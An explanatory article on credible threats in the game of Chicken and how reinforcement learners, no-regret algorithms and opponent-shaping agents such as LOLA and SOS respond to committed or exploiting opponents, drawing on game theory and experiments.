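# Do learning agents give in to credible threats? Chicken, extortion and resistance

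## What is a credible threat, and why is it studied with the game of Chicken?

A threat is a stated or implied intention to harm another party unless it meets a demand, where carrying out the threat would also harm the threatener. Examples are a union threatening a costly strike over a few cents an hour and a government promising massive retaliation for a small encroachment. The threat is credible if its target has good reason to expect the other side to carry it out. Economists and military strategists developed much of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, for people and governments able to think about one another's motives. Reinforcement learners, a common kind of artificial agent, work more simply, by trying actions and gradually favouring those that have given the highest payoffs. Whether such an agent concedes to a credible threat depends on the payoffs from conceding and refusing, and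 the game of Chicken is small enough to work out the answer by hand.

In game theory a game is a list of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. Chicken is a general-sum game, meaning that the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, gives the game these payoffs, with driver A's first in each cell:

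| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| A goes straight | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

Suppose A is sure that B will go straight. A gets 0 by swerving and −30 by going straight, so A's best response (the action with the highest payoff against what the other player is doing) is to swerve. If A is sure that B will swerve, A gets 40 by going straight and 30 by swerving. Each driver therefore wants to do the opposite of the other. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others', and Chicken has two in which nobody randomises: A goes straight and B swerves, or the reverse. Both swerving gives the largest total, 60, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could gain 10 by going straight.

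There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. If B goes straight with probability q, A expects:

- from swerving, 30(1 − q) + 0q = 30 − 30q
- from going straight, 40(1 − q) − 30q = 40 − 70q

Swerving and going straight have the same expected payoff when q = 1/4. If each driver goes straight a quarter of the time, neither can do better by changing. They crash one time in sixteen, and each expects 22.5, less than the 30 each would get if both always swerved.

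A driver who thinks the chance of the other going straight is above this same 1/4 does better to swerve, so a threat in this game can work even when it is far from certain to be carried out. A worse crash lowers the threshold, to 1/31 if the crash payoff is −300 instead of −30.

Hutter compares Chicken with the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of failed cooperation. With these numbers, the games differ only in the payoff for mutual aggression, which is −30 for each player in Chicken and 10 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing an aggressor therefore gets 10 by fighting back and 0 by yielding. Aggression is the better action whatever the other player does, so nobody gains leverage by being visibly determined to attack. Threats are studied with Chicken because there, if a player convinces the other of that determination, the other's best move is to yield.

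The payoffs in the table do not determine which driver should yield. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, examines a similar game in which two people can each claim an asset worth V, and each loses c if both claim it. In the randomising equilibrium, each claims with probability V/(V + c), so for V = 99 and c = 1 they fight almost every time and each has an expected payoff of zero. An arbitrator's coin toss or a shared custom about ownership can end the fighting simply by leading both people to expect the same outcome. A player who makes a threat is trying to get both to expect the outcome that favours that player.

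### The threat as a sequence of moves

The Chicken table leaves out timing, and timing matters a great deal for threats. One side makes a demand. The target complies or refuses. After a refusal, the threatener either executes the threat or retreats. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, use a version with money, in which the threatener demands the larger part of $20:

| Course of events | Target gets | Threatener gets |
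|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 7 | 13 |
| Target refuses, threatener retreats | 17 | 3 |
| Target refuses, threatener executes | 0 | 0 |

We can solve such a game by working backwards from the last move. Once the target has refused, the threatener chooses between 3 and 0, and takes 3. The threat is therefore empty, and a target who foresees this refuses and collects 17. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, made the general point that the threatener never has an interest in carrying out such a threat, either before the target acts or after the target refuses. He distinguished this from the case of someone who says they will fight if attacked and would in fact want to. That person is only reporting their incentives, so the target has no reason to doubt them.

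A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Extortion and trade negotiations*, adds an earlier move, in which the would-be threatener can choose to leave the target alone. The threatener must like the target's surrender best, the target must find surrender worse than being left alone, and carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than either retreating or never having threatened. Without that last condition, the threatener would be happy to do the harm anyway, so the threat's credibility would not be in doubt.

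Targets are seldom certain whether a threat will be carried out. In the money game, a target who thinks execution has probability p compares a sure 7 from complying with an expected 17(1 − p) from refusing, and should comply only if p exceeds 10/17, about 59%. A harsher demand raises this threshold. If complying left the target with 2, p would have to exceed 88%. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the point with a bank robber who threatens to blow up himself and the teller. As The Daily Beast's *The GOP Masters of the Credible Threat* retells it, the teller hands over some cash, the robber notices that there is more and demands the rest, and the teller refuses, because complying now costs too much given how likely the teller thinks the bomb threat is to be real.

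People do not behave quite as the backward calculation implies. Dufwenberg and colleagues had 294 participants play the money game and variants of it, and in half the sessions let the potential punisher send a free-form message first. The messages were not binding, so on the standard account they should have had no effect. With the payoffs above, targets complied 35% of the time without messages and 63% with them. In the simple two-step games, when the target refused, players punished 43% of the time if they had sent a threat and 18% if they had sent some other message. The punishment comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants chose whether to threaten and the angrier ones may have threatened more. Across all the games, the actual rate of punishment was 30% both with and without messages.

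The participants' stated beliefs help explain the gap. In the two-step games with messages, targets put the chance of punishment at 60% on average, while the potential punishers' stated plans averaged 45%. The paper attributes the willingness to punish at all to anger: people who expected compliance and did not get it will give up some of their own payoff to hurt the other side. That may well be true of people, but an agent that cares only about its own payoff would not punish out of anger, so something else must make its threats credible.

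### What makes a costly threat credible

Schelling's answer was commitment, a move that fixes one's later action so that the other side must take it as given. His example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He now has no reason to go higher and can show the seller the contract, so he gains by limiting his own choices. In Chicken, the usual example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If B sees A do this, B can get 0 by swerving or −30 by going straight, so B swerves and A gets 40.

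*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, lists four ways a threatener can become believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational. Suppose the threatener in the money game puts up a forfeit of 5, to be lost by backing down. After a refusal, retreating would then pay 3 − 5 = −2 and carrying out the threat would pay 0, so the threatener would do better to carry it out. The target can see this and complies, so the threatener neither loses the forfeit nor has to punish anyone.

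A commitment works only if the other player can observe it and it can't be reversed. *Strategic moves and commitment* explains that a player could falsely claim a commitment nobody can observe, and that a reversible one leaves the game unchanged. Schelling found that contractual commitments are easier to undo than they seem. The seller of the house can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise the sale will go through at $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. He also saw that if two people bargain by letter and each signs a binding demand before the other's arrives, they are stuck with incompatible positions. In Chicken, that outcome gives each player −30, and every race to commit first risks it.

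Discussions of threats often conflate an unconditional commitment, a conditional threat and a rule of punishment in a repeated game. Throwing away the steering wheel is an unconditional commitment, because A will then go straight whatever B does. This is enough in Chicken because B's best response is to swerve, which is what A wants.

A conditional threat ties the threatener's action to the target's. The money game needs one because the target has no reason to comply if the threatener will destroy the $20 regardless. In Chicken, a conditional threat and an unconditional commitment lead to different outcomes. Suppose B moves first and A has committed to copying B's move. B gets 30 for swerving and −30 for going straight, so B swerves, A swerves too, and each gets 30. A must commit to going straight if B does, when it would rather swerve, and to swerving if B does, when it would rather go straight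 and get 40. Schelling gave an example in which a player must likewise commit to the opposite of what it would otherwise do in both cases, and he called this a threat and a promise at once.

Drivers can make a threat of punishment credible without throwing away a steering wheel or signing a contract if they will play again. Suppose they play two rounds of Chicken under a rule that both swerve in the first. If they do, they play the randomising equilibrium in the second, worth 22.5 each. If only one driver goes straight in the first round, that driver must swerve in the second while the other goes straight. Following the rule yields 30 + 22.5 = 52.5, while breaking it yields 40 + 0 = 40. The punishment is credible because the rule always prescribes an equilibrium of Chicken in the second round, so neither driver wants to depart from it at any point. Myerson gives a similar example, in which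 a prisoner's dilemma is followed by a game with one good and one bad equilibrium, and concludes that past conduct can credibly change later play only if the later game has more than one equilibrium. Versions of this argument for long-running games are known as the folk theorem.

Repetition doesn't make a threat credible when each round has only one credible outcome. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts with a chain store that faces a known number of potential competitors, one after another. Each competitor chooses whether to enter the market. If one enters, the store gets 0 for giving way or −1 for fighting, so its only reason to fight is to deter later competitors. In the last round there are none left to deter, so the store gives way. Fighting in the second-to-last round therefore can't deter the last competitor, and the same reasoning applies to every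 earlier round, so every competitor enters and the store never fights.

Kreps and Wilson showed that a small doubt about the store's motives is enough to undo this result. Suppose competitors think there is a 10% chance that the store profits from fighting, and that unopposed entry is worth 1/2 to a competitor and a fight −1/2. Every competitor then stays out until only three rounds remain, however long the series is. Even a store that loses money by fighting would fight an early entrant, because giving way once would reveal that it loses money by fighting and lead all the others to enter. Schelling had already proposed a practical version of this idea, in which a threatener breaks one large threat into a series of small ones and carries out the first few, at little loss to itself, as a lesson.

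### Learning a policy from payoffs

All of these arguments concern players who look ahead. A learning agent has a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, and adjusts that rule according to the payoffs that follow. For a single round of Chicken the policy can be one number, the probability of going straight. For repeated play it can be a set of such probabilities, one for each thing the other driver might have done last time. The agents in Hutter's experiments begin with nearly neutral probabilities. After each round an agent works out how its expected payoff would change if it altered its own parameters slightly, and moves them a small step in the direction that raises the payoff:

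new parameter = old parameter + learning rate × slope of the expected payoff

The learning rate sets the size of each step, and Hutter's agents typically take a thousand steps. An agent that does not know the payoff table can estimate the slope from experience by making an action more likely when it has led to a higher payoff than usual.

The simplest agent of this kind is a naive learner, which calculates the slope as if the other driver were a fixed part of the environment. It has no representation of a demand, a bluff or a reputation. The other driver affects it only through the payoffs, so an announcement alone has no effect, but a driver who keeps going straight makes it learn to swerve more, whether or not anyone intended a threat.

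## Why does a payoff-maximising learner give way to an opponent that will not?

Suppose that in the first Chicken table the learner swerves with probability s and its opponent goes straight with probability q. The learner's expected payoff is the average of what swerving and going straight each bring, weighted by how often it does each:

s(30 − 30q) + (1 − s)(40 − 70q)

Let s be the learner's probability of swerving and q the opponent's probability of going straight. Raising s changes the learner's expected payoff at a rate of 40q − 10, which is the payoff from swerving minus the payoff from going straight. A naive learner follows this slope. When q is above 1/4, the same threshold as for a driver who reasons about the game, the slope is positive and each learning step raises s. The slope does not depend on s, so learning does not stop halfway. Against an opponent that always goes straight,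 the slope is 30, and the learner ends up swerving almost every time, which gives it 0 and the opponent 40.

A strong habit of going straight slows learning. Programmers often keep a probability between 0 and 1 by having the learner adjust an underlying score θ, with s = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope with respect to θ is then s(1 − s)(40q − 10), which is small when the learner is nearly certain of its choice. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an opponent that never swerves, a learner that starts at s = 0.5 reaches 0.95 in about 80 steps. One that starts at s = 0.05 also reaches 0.95, but takes about twice as long.

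If both drivers are naive learners, their relative learning speeds can determine which of them yields. Suppose both begin by going straight half the time and A learns ten times as fast as B. Each driver's chance of going straight is above the 1/4 threshold, so both start to swerve more. A's chance drops below 1/4 while B's is still close to a half. B then does better by going straight, while A still does better by swerving. They settle with A swerving and B going straight, so learning slowly in Chicken works rather like a commitment.

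### Q-learning

Many reinforcement learners keep estimates of what their actions are worth instead of following a slope. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, stores the estimates in a table. After taking an action and receiving a payoff, the learner revises that action's entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × payoff

Here α is the learning rate. The full version adds a discounted estimate of payoffs from later rounds to the current payoff, and it can keep separate estimates for different situations. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random, which is called exploration.

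Suppose a Q-learner with α = 0.1 has been playing someone who always swerved, so its estimates are 30 for swerving and 40 for going straight. A new opponent now goes straight every time. This example leaves out exploration and future rounds. Two crashes lower the estimate for going straight to 33 and then 26.7, and the learner switches to swerving. But the payoff for swerving is now 0, so that estimate falls to 27 and then 24.3, and the learner goes straight again and crashes. As both estimates fall, the learner alternates between the two moves, with longer and longer spells of swerving between crashes. The estimate for swerving can't fall below 0, however, while each crash moves the estimate for going straight closer to −30. The ninth crash, in round 61, takes the estimate for going straight below 0, and the learner swerves from then on.

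Exploration matters because a Q-learner only revises its estimate for an action when it takes that action. If the learner started with an estimate of −40 for swerving and never explored, it would go straight and crash forever, since −30 looks better than −40. With ε = 0.1, it swerves by chance about once in twenty rounds, and three of these swerves are enough to raise the estimate above −30. Once it has learned to swerve, exploration still makes it go straight and crash about once in twenty rounds, so it averages −1.5 a round and its opponent averages 36.5. These crashes are much too rare to deter the opponent, who would do better by swerving only if the learner went straight more than a quarter of the time.

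### Regret, and what a committed opponent can be sure of

The arguments so far concern two particular learning rules, but a more general result covers every no-regret algorithm. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) defines regret as the average amount per round by which a learner's earnings fall short of what the best single action in hindsight would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. An algorithm is no-regret if this average shrinks towards zero as play goes on, whatever the opponent does.

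If an opponent goes straight for 1,000 rounds, the best single action is swerving, which would have earned 0. The Q-learner in the example above crashed nine times and lost 270 points, so its regret is 0.27 a round and falling. A driver who refused to swerve would have lost 30,000 points, and its regret would stay at 30 a round however long it played. Against an opponent that never swerves, a no-regret algorithm must therefore give way in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

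The comparison measures what swerving would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made, and ignores the possibility that the opponent might have moved differently against a driver who held out. Crandall and Goodrich (2011) criticise the measure in general on these grounds in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*. They observe that most no-regret algorithms put a lower limit on the learner's average payoff but learn short-sighted strategies in many important repeated games.

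An algorithm that always takes the action with the best past total does not qualify as no-regret, because an opponent able to predict it can make every choice turn out badly. Hartline notes that Q-learning with a single table entry per action is related to this rule. The standard remedy is to randomise. An algorithm called exponential weights makes the chance of each action proportional to (1 + ε) raised to the power of that action's total past payoff divided by h, where h is the range of possible payoffs and ε is now the learning rate. With k actions, n rounds and a suitable ε, its expected regret per round is at most

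2h × √(ln k / n)

In Chicken the payoffs span 70 points and there are two actions, so over 10,000 rounds the limit on the learner's average regret is about 1.17 points a round. Against an opponent that always goes straight, each crash gives the learner 30 points less than swerving would, so the learner can expect to crash in at most 3.9% of rounds.

The actual number of crashes depends on the learning rate. At the rate used for this limit, about 0.008, the learner should crash about 195 times in the 10,000 rounds. A rate ten times as high cuts this to about 20, but Hartline explains that higher learning rates in general also make the algorithm more sensitive to misleading runs of payoffs. A stubborn opponent loses 70 points in each crash compared with getting its way. But 195 crashes take away only about 3% of the 400,000 points it could have earned, so a patient opponent would put up with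 them.

One benchmark for the opponent's gain is what it would get by committing to a strategy in advance. Economists call the player who commits first a Stackelberg leader. The leader announces a strategy, which may involve randomising, and the follower plays a best response. The leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can get this way. In Chicken, if the leader goes straight with probability q above 1/4, the follower swerves and the leader gets 30 + 10q. If q is below 1/4, the follower goes straight and the leader gets −30q. The leader therefore does best by committing to go straight every time, which gives it a Stackelberg value of 40.

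In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that over a long game, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. They assume only that the learner has no action that some other choice always matches or beats. The opponent plays its best commitment in every round, adjusted slightly if necessary so that the response it wants is strictly the best one for the learner. Any other response then lowers the learner's expected payoff by at least some fixed amount. Because the learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the share of rounds in which it responds differently must shrink towards zero. The opponent doesn't need to know which algorithm it is facing, or to announce anything.

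This guarantee holds for one opponent and one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the committed player gets strictly less than its Stackelberg value. That player can still secure a related value, calculated by assuming that the learners coordinate their responses in a particular way.

### A stronger guarantee that still leaves the learner swerving

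An opponent can get even more than its Stackelberg value against no-regret learners that nearly always choose the action with the best past total, such as exponential weights. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which such a learner chooses between Left, Mid and Right, and the opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. The table below lists the opponent's payoff first in each cell.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
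|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. The opponent then switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 a round, so its small lead soon disappears, and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now earn more, but its total still includes the losses it would have made in the first half, and it catches up only at the very end. While the learner plays Right, the opponent gets 2 a round, which averages about 1 over the whole game.

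Low regret on a stricter measure, called swap regret, rules this out. Swap regret measures, for each action, how much more the learner would have earned by playing another action in the rounds in which it took that one. The learner in this game has high swap regret, because Mid would have earned 1 more in nearly every round in which it played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, no opponent can do better in the long run than its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) adds that low swap regret is necessary for this guarantee, because for any algorithm without it, there is some game in which an opponent can get substantially more.

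The protection does not stop a learner from swerving in Chicken. It limits what the opponent can gain, but the limit in Chicken is 40, the highest payoff in the table. Every no-regret learner in Chicken already has this protection. With two actions, the possible swaps are to replace going straight with swerving, to replace swerving with going straight, or to do both at once. A no-regret learner has little to gain from either replacement, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the two. Deng and colleagues used this argument to show that no regret implies no swap regret whenever the learner has two actions.

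The learner's payoff at this point is 0 a round. It could have guaranteed that much without learning anything, by always swerving, and it would get 30 if both drivers swerved. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the best long-run reply to a learner with the stronger guarantee, no swap regret, is to play one's Stackelberg strategy in every round, which in Chicken means always going straight.

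Two such learners therefore have a reason to stop learning in Chicken. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) points out that either player could abandon its learning algorithm and guarantee itself its Stackelberg value, as long as the other kept learning. Both would be content to keep learning only if each already earned close to that value. That would take nearly 80 points a round between them, and the table never yields more than 60. At least one driver therefore always stands to gain by ceasing to learn and committing to go straight, but if both do so, they crash every time.

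### Bully and Godfather

Michael Littman and Peter Stone had already tested Q-learners against opponents designed to exploit them. They were interested in auctions of radio licences, where bidders are not allowed to talk to one another but can threaten a rival by driving up the price of a licence the rival wants. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2002), they reduced the problem to repeated two-player games and wrote two simple strategies for leading a learner.

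Bully finds the action that gives it the highest payoff when the other player best-responds, and plays that action in every round. In Chicken, it goes straight. Godfather makes a conditional threat. It picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels, where a player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In Chicken, both players swerve in this pair. Godfather swerves in the first round and after any round in which the other player swerved. If the other player went straight, Godfather goes straight in the next round, which holds the other player to its security level even if Godfather itself does badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy amounts to tit-for-tat.

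Littman and Stone tested both strategies against two kinds of Q-learner. One kind had no memory. The other remembered its own last action and kept separate estimates for each case, so it could learn that going straight now would bring a lower payoff in the next round. Both kinds had a learning rate of 0.1, explored in a tenth of the rounds, and used a discount factor of 0.9, which gives future payoffs considerable weight. Each pair played 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds and then over 100 repetitions.

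Their version of Chicken is milder than the one used so far. Each player gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Swerving is the better choice only if the other player goes straight more than half the time. Each column below shows the average payoff per round to the player named at the top.

| | Q-learner without memory | Q-learner with memory | Bully | Godfather |
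|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a Q-learner without memory | 2.452 | 2.535 | 3.375 | 2.849 |
| Against a Q-learner with memory | 2.391 | 2.868 | 3.374 | 2.948 |

The 3.375 in the table is Bully's payoff, not the learner's. The two are easy to confuse, particularly in Stone and Littman's slides for *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, which round the figure to 3.4. A Q-learner that has learned to swerve still goes straight in one round in twenty because it explores, so Bully should get 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. The learner gets 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.475, less than half as much and just under its security level of 1.5. The learner with memory did no better against Bully, because remembering its own moves could not help it predict an opponent that always makes the same move.

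Godfather's threat also worked. If the learner with memory swerves except when it explores, both players get about 2.948 a round, which again matches the table. The learner gives in to a threat here just as it does against Bully, but its payoff is twice as high because Godfather demands only that both players swerve. Bully gets more for itself than Godfather does, so an opponent that cares only about its own payoff would choose Bully.

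Two learners without memory usually ended with one swerving and the other going straight. Which one swerved varied from run to run, so the average payoff is close to the midpoint, 2.5, and the spread is large. More surprisingly, two learners with memory came close to mutual cooperation, as did Godfather with a learner that had no memory. Littman and Stone found that this cooperation was not fully stable. The learners swerved for a while and then tried going straight, which raised their payoff at first. They went back to swerving once the other player adapted or punished them, and the cycle repeated every few dozen rounds.

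They ran the same strategies in three other games, in which mutual cooperation also pays 3 and mutual defection 1. In deadlock, cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. In the assurance game, each player does best by matching the other's action. The prisoner's dilemma is the third. These are the payoffs to Bully and Godfather:

| | Bully, learner without memory | Bully, learner with memory | Godfather, learner without memory | Godfather, learner with memory |
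|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2.950 | 2.950 | 2.808 | 2.805 |
| Assurance | 2.850 | 2.850 | 1.387 | 2.805 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.202 | 1.198 | 1.383 | 2.947 |

Stubbornness has a different effect in each game. In the assurance game, Bully always cooperates, the learner matches it, and both do well, whereas two learners without memory averaged only 1.431. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully gets about 1.2 because the learner's best response to constant defection is to defect as well. Bully profits at the learner's expense only in Chicken. Godfather's results depend on the learner's memory, especially in the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, because a learner that can't connect a punishment with its own previous move seldom learns to avoid it.

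Bully relies on the other player to adapt. Littman and Stone did not report any games between the leading strategies, but the outcome follows from the rules. Two Bullies in Chicken crash in every round and get 1 each, while two Godfathers swerve in every round and get 3 each. The paper also suggests that an agent could gain by convincing would-be leaders that it can't recognise the effects of its own actions, because threatening it would then be pointless. An ordinary Q-learner has no way to convey this, and in Chicken the claim would be false.

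### People playing against algorithms

The people who wrote the Bully program knew how Q-learning works. Experiments have also tested how people play against a machine when they aren't told how it chooses. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people played several games for money, once each, with either another person or an AI agent whose choices imitated earlier human play. In the Chicken game, each player got 70 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 20 and the defector got 100. Of the 204 participants, 69% of those paired with a person cooperated, compared with 56% of those paired with an AI agent.

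About as many participants expected the AI to cooperate (70%) as expected a person to (67%). Among those who expected cooperation, 73% cooperated with a person and 57% with the AI. The difference was larger in a game where the second player already knew that the first had trusted them, with 75% returning a person's trust and 34% the AI's. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the Chicken experiment with other descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated and participants were somewhat less inclined to exploit the AI. Since these agents did not learn and each game lasted one round, the results show only that people have fewer qualms about taking advantage of a machine than of a person when they expect the other player to yield.

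In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) tested whether people can teach a machine to yield. They had 681 people play 40 rounds against one of five learning algorithms, mostly over the internet. The game was a market with two firms, each choosing how much to produce. It resembles Chicken because a firm does best to produce little when the other produces a lot, and if both produce 54 units, neither earns anything. In equilibrium each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296. A firm that can commit to its output produces 54 and earns 1,458, while the other cuts back to 27 and earns 729.

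The participants knew that they were playing a computer but not which rule it followed. Across all games, they produced an average of 47.95 units and the computers 34.39. The difference was clearest against an algorithm that played its best response to the participant's last choice, plus a little noise. In the main internet sessions, people produced 52 units against it and it produced 28, close to the outcome with a committed leader. One person chose 55 in all 40 rounds, and the algorithm quickly settled near the follower's quantity.

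Experience seems to have made people more aggressive. Dürsch and colleagues counted a participant as a leader if they produced at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. Against the best-response algorithm, 19% of first-time players and 32% of repeat players met this standard. Some of the increase may reflect who came back, because internet players chose whether to play again and could pick the same opponent. Most also played for a place on a public high-score list rather than for money. First-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit on average against the best-response algorithm, so many of them gave up some profit to learn how it behaved.

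How quickly the algorithm adapted mattered here too. Fictitious play, another algorithm, chose its best response to all of the participant's past play rather than to the last round alone. People gained an advantage over it gradually, whereas they had one over the best-response algorithm almost at once. The reinforcement-learning algorithm was erratic. People earned less than the equilibrium profit against it on average, yet nine of the ten best scores came from games in which it happened to get stuck at low quantities.

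One participant earned more against the best-response algorithm than a committed leader could, by repeating a cycle of roughly 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. Producing 108 units flooded the market at a loss and led the algorithm to produce nothing in the next round. The participant then made large profits for three rounds while the algorithm's output recovered. The cycle averages 1,520 a round, compared with 1,458 for steady leadership, and Dürsch and colleagues report that the best possible cycle earns 1,522. After two of the games, the participant commented "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

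Only one of the five algorithms earned more than the people who played against it. It copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, explain its success with a game of Chicken. Suppose the imitator starts by swerving and its opponent goes straight. With the payoffs in the first Chicken table, the opponent gets 40 and the imitator 0, so the imitator goes straight in the next round. It never changes back, because its opponent never again earns more than it does. If both go straight they earn the same, and if the opponent swerves the imitator earns more. The opponent gets 40 once, but can then get only 0 or −30 in each later round. It could have had 30 every round by swerving from the start. A payoff-maximising learner in the imitator's place would find that swerving earns 30 more than crashing, but the imitator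 compares its payoff only with its opponent's, and the two are equal in a crash.

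## What happens when an agent learns to exploit the other's learning?

Bully profits from a learner without learning anything, and the participant who tricked the market algorithm had to find the winning cycle by hand. Researchers have since built agents that discover such tactics through training. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its behaviour for its effect on what the other agent learns. In Chicken, a shaper may benefit from going straight and accepting some crashes now if this makes the other driver swerve later.

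### Looking one learning step ahead

The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A naive learner treats the other player as fixed, but a LOLA agent accounts for how the other player's next learning step would change its own payoff.

The first Chicken table is enough to show the difference. Let a be driver A's probability of going straight and b be driver B's. A's expected payoff is then

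30 + 10a − 30b − 40ab

and B's is the same with a and b exchanged. Suppose both probabilities are 1/2. If A is a naive learner, its slope is 10 − 40b = −10, so it learns to swerve more.

If A uses LOLA, it first works out where B is heading. A naive learner in B's place has a slope of 10 − 40a, so its next probability of going straight will be

b′ = b + η(10 − 40a)

Here η is the size of the learning step that A assumes B will take. LOLA puts b′ in place of b in A's expected payoff and calculates how the result changes with a. The new slope is

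(10 − 40b′) + 40η(30 + 40a)

With η = 0.01, B is about to move from 0.5 to 0.4. The first part of the formula is the naive slope at B's new position, which is −6. The second part is the shaping term. If A raises its own probability of going straight by one percentage point, B's next step lowers b by an extra 0.4 of a point, and this is worth something to A because A does better when B swerves. The shaping term comes to 20, so the whole slope is +14. A naive learner would swerve more from this position, and LOLA goes straight more. (This is the version in Hutter's experiments. The original LOLA keeps the shaping term but ignores B's new position in the first part.)

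The calculation assumes that B is a naive learner. If B also uses LOLA, both drivers start with a slope of +14. As long as their probabilities stay equal, the slope is 18 − 8a, which is positive up to a = 1. Both drivers therefore learn to go straight every time. This would make a naive learner swerve, but because both use LOLA, they crash in every round.

LOLA can also make an agent refuse a bad deal. Hutter applies it to a version of the ultimatum game in which a proposer either splits $10 fairly, at $5 each, or keeps $8 and offers $2. The responder always accepts the fair split but can reject the unfair one, leaving both with nothing. Because $2 is better than nothing, learning always moves a naive responder towards accepting unfair offers more often. The proposer does better with fair offers only if the responder accepts unfair ones less than 5/8 of the time.

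A LOLA responder takes this second fact into account. Suppose the proposer makes fair offers half the time, the responder accepts half of the unfair ones, and the assumed step size is 0.05. Accepting more often directly raises the responder's payoff at a rate of 0.9. It also makes the proposer's next step less favourable to fair offers, which lowers that payoff at a rate of 1.6. The net effect is −0.7, so the responder learns to refuse more often. Hutter finds the same reversal for part of the range of strategies, using a larger assumed step and a different way of representing the probabilities. He plots the direction of learning at each point rather than the results of long runs. Refusing benefits the responder only if the proposer is still learning. If the proposer will always offer $2, each refusal costs the responder $2.

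### A safeguard, and its price

Alistair Letcher and colleagues devised Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, to prevent LOLA learners from harming each other. SOS multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. It uses the largest number that keeps the resulting step from pointing against the direction the learner would take if it only anticipated the opponent's move, and that makes the learner stop wherever a naive learner would stop.

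Letcher and colleagues illustrated the problem with the tandem game. Two players choose numbers x and y, and receive −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y. Each would like a large number for itself and a small one for the other. Two naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and their payoffs add up to 0. Two LOLA learners each raise their number to push the other's down. If each assumes the other's learning step is 0.1, they settle where x + y is about 1.31, and their payoffs add up to −0.82. The researchers called this behaviour arrogant. Two SOS learners settle where x + y = 1, as naive learners do.

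But when Hutter paired the two methods in this game, the LOLA learner exploited the SOS learner. The people who choose which agent to deploy therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both chose SOS, yet each does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses. Hutter expects both to choose LOLA unless they can coordinate.

The safeguard also removes LOLA's ability to refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game. The responder can only raise or lower a single probability, and anticipating the proposer's step always points towards accepting more. An SOS responder can't move the other way, so it learns to accept unfair offers, as a naive responder does.

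### How far ahead to look in Chicken

In Hutter's Chicken experiments, each agent can predict how the other will act against it and respond to the prediction. An agent's policy therefore consists of four probabilities: how often it relies on a prediction, how often it swerves when it doesn't, and how often it swerves after predicting each of the other's two moves. Hutter requires each agent to act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand, so that the agents don't predict each other's predictions forever.

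When two naive learners play each other, one learns always to swerve and the other always to go straight, rather than using this ability to reach a compromise. Small differences in their starting probabilities decide which one swerves. They average 20 points each, compared with 30 if both swerved.

Hutter then gave the agents LOLA and varied η, the size of the learning step each agent assumes its opponent will take. The opponent's real learning rate was always 1, so an agent with η = 3 looks roughly three steps ahead. The table shows the payoff to the agent on the left after 1,000 learning steps, averaged over 100 runs.

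| LOLA agent | Against η = 1 | Against η = 3 | Against η = 10 | Against η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| η = 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| η = 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| η = 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

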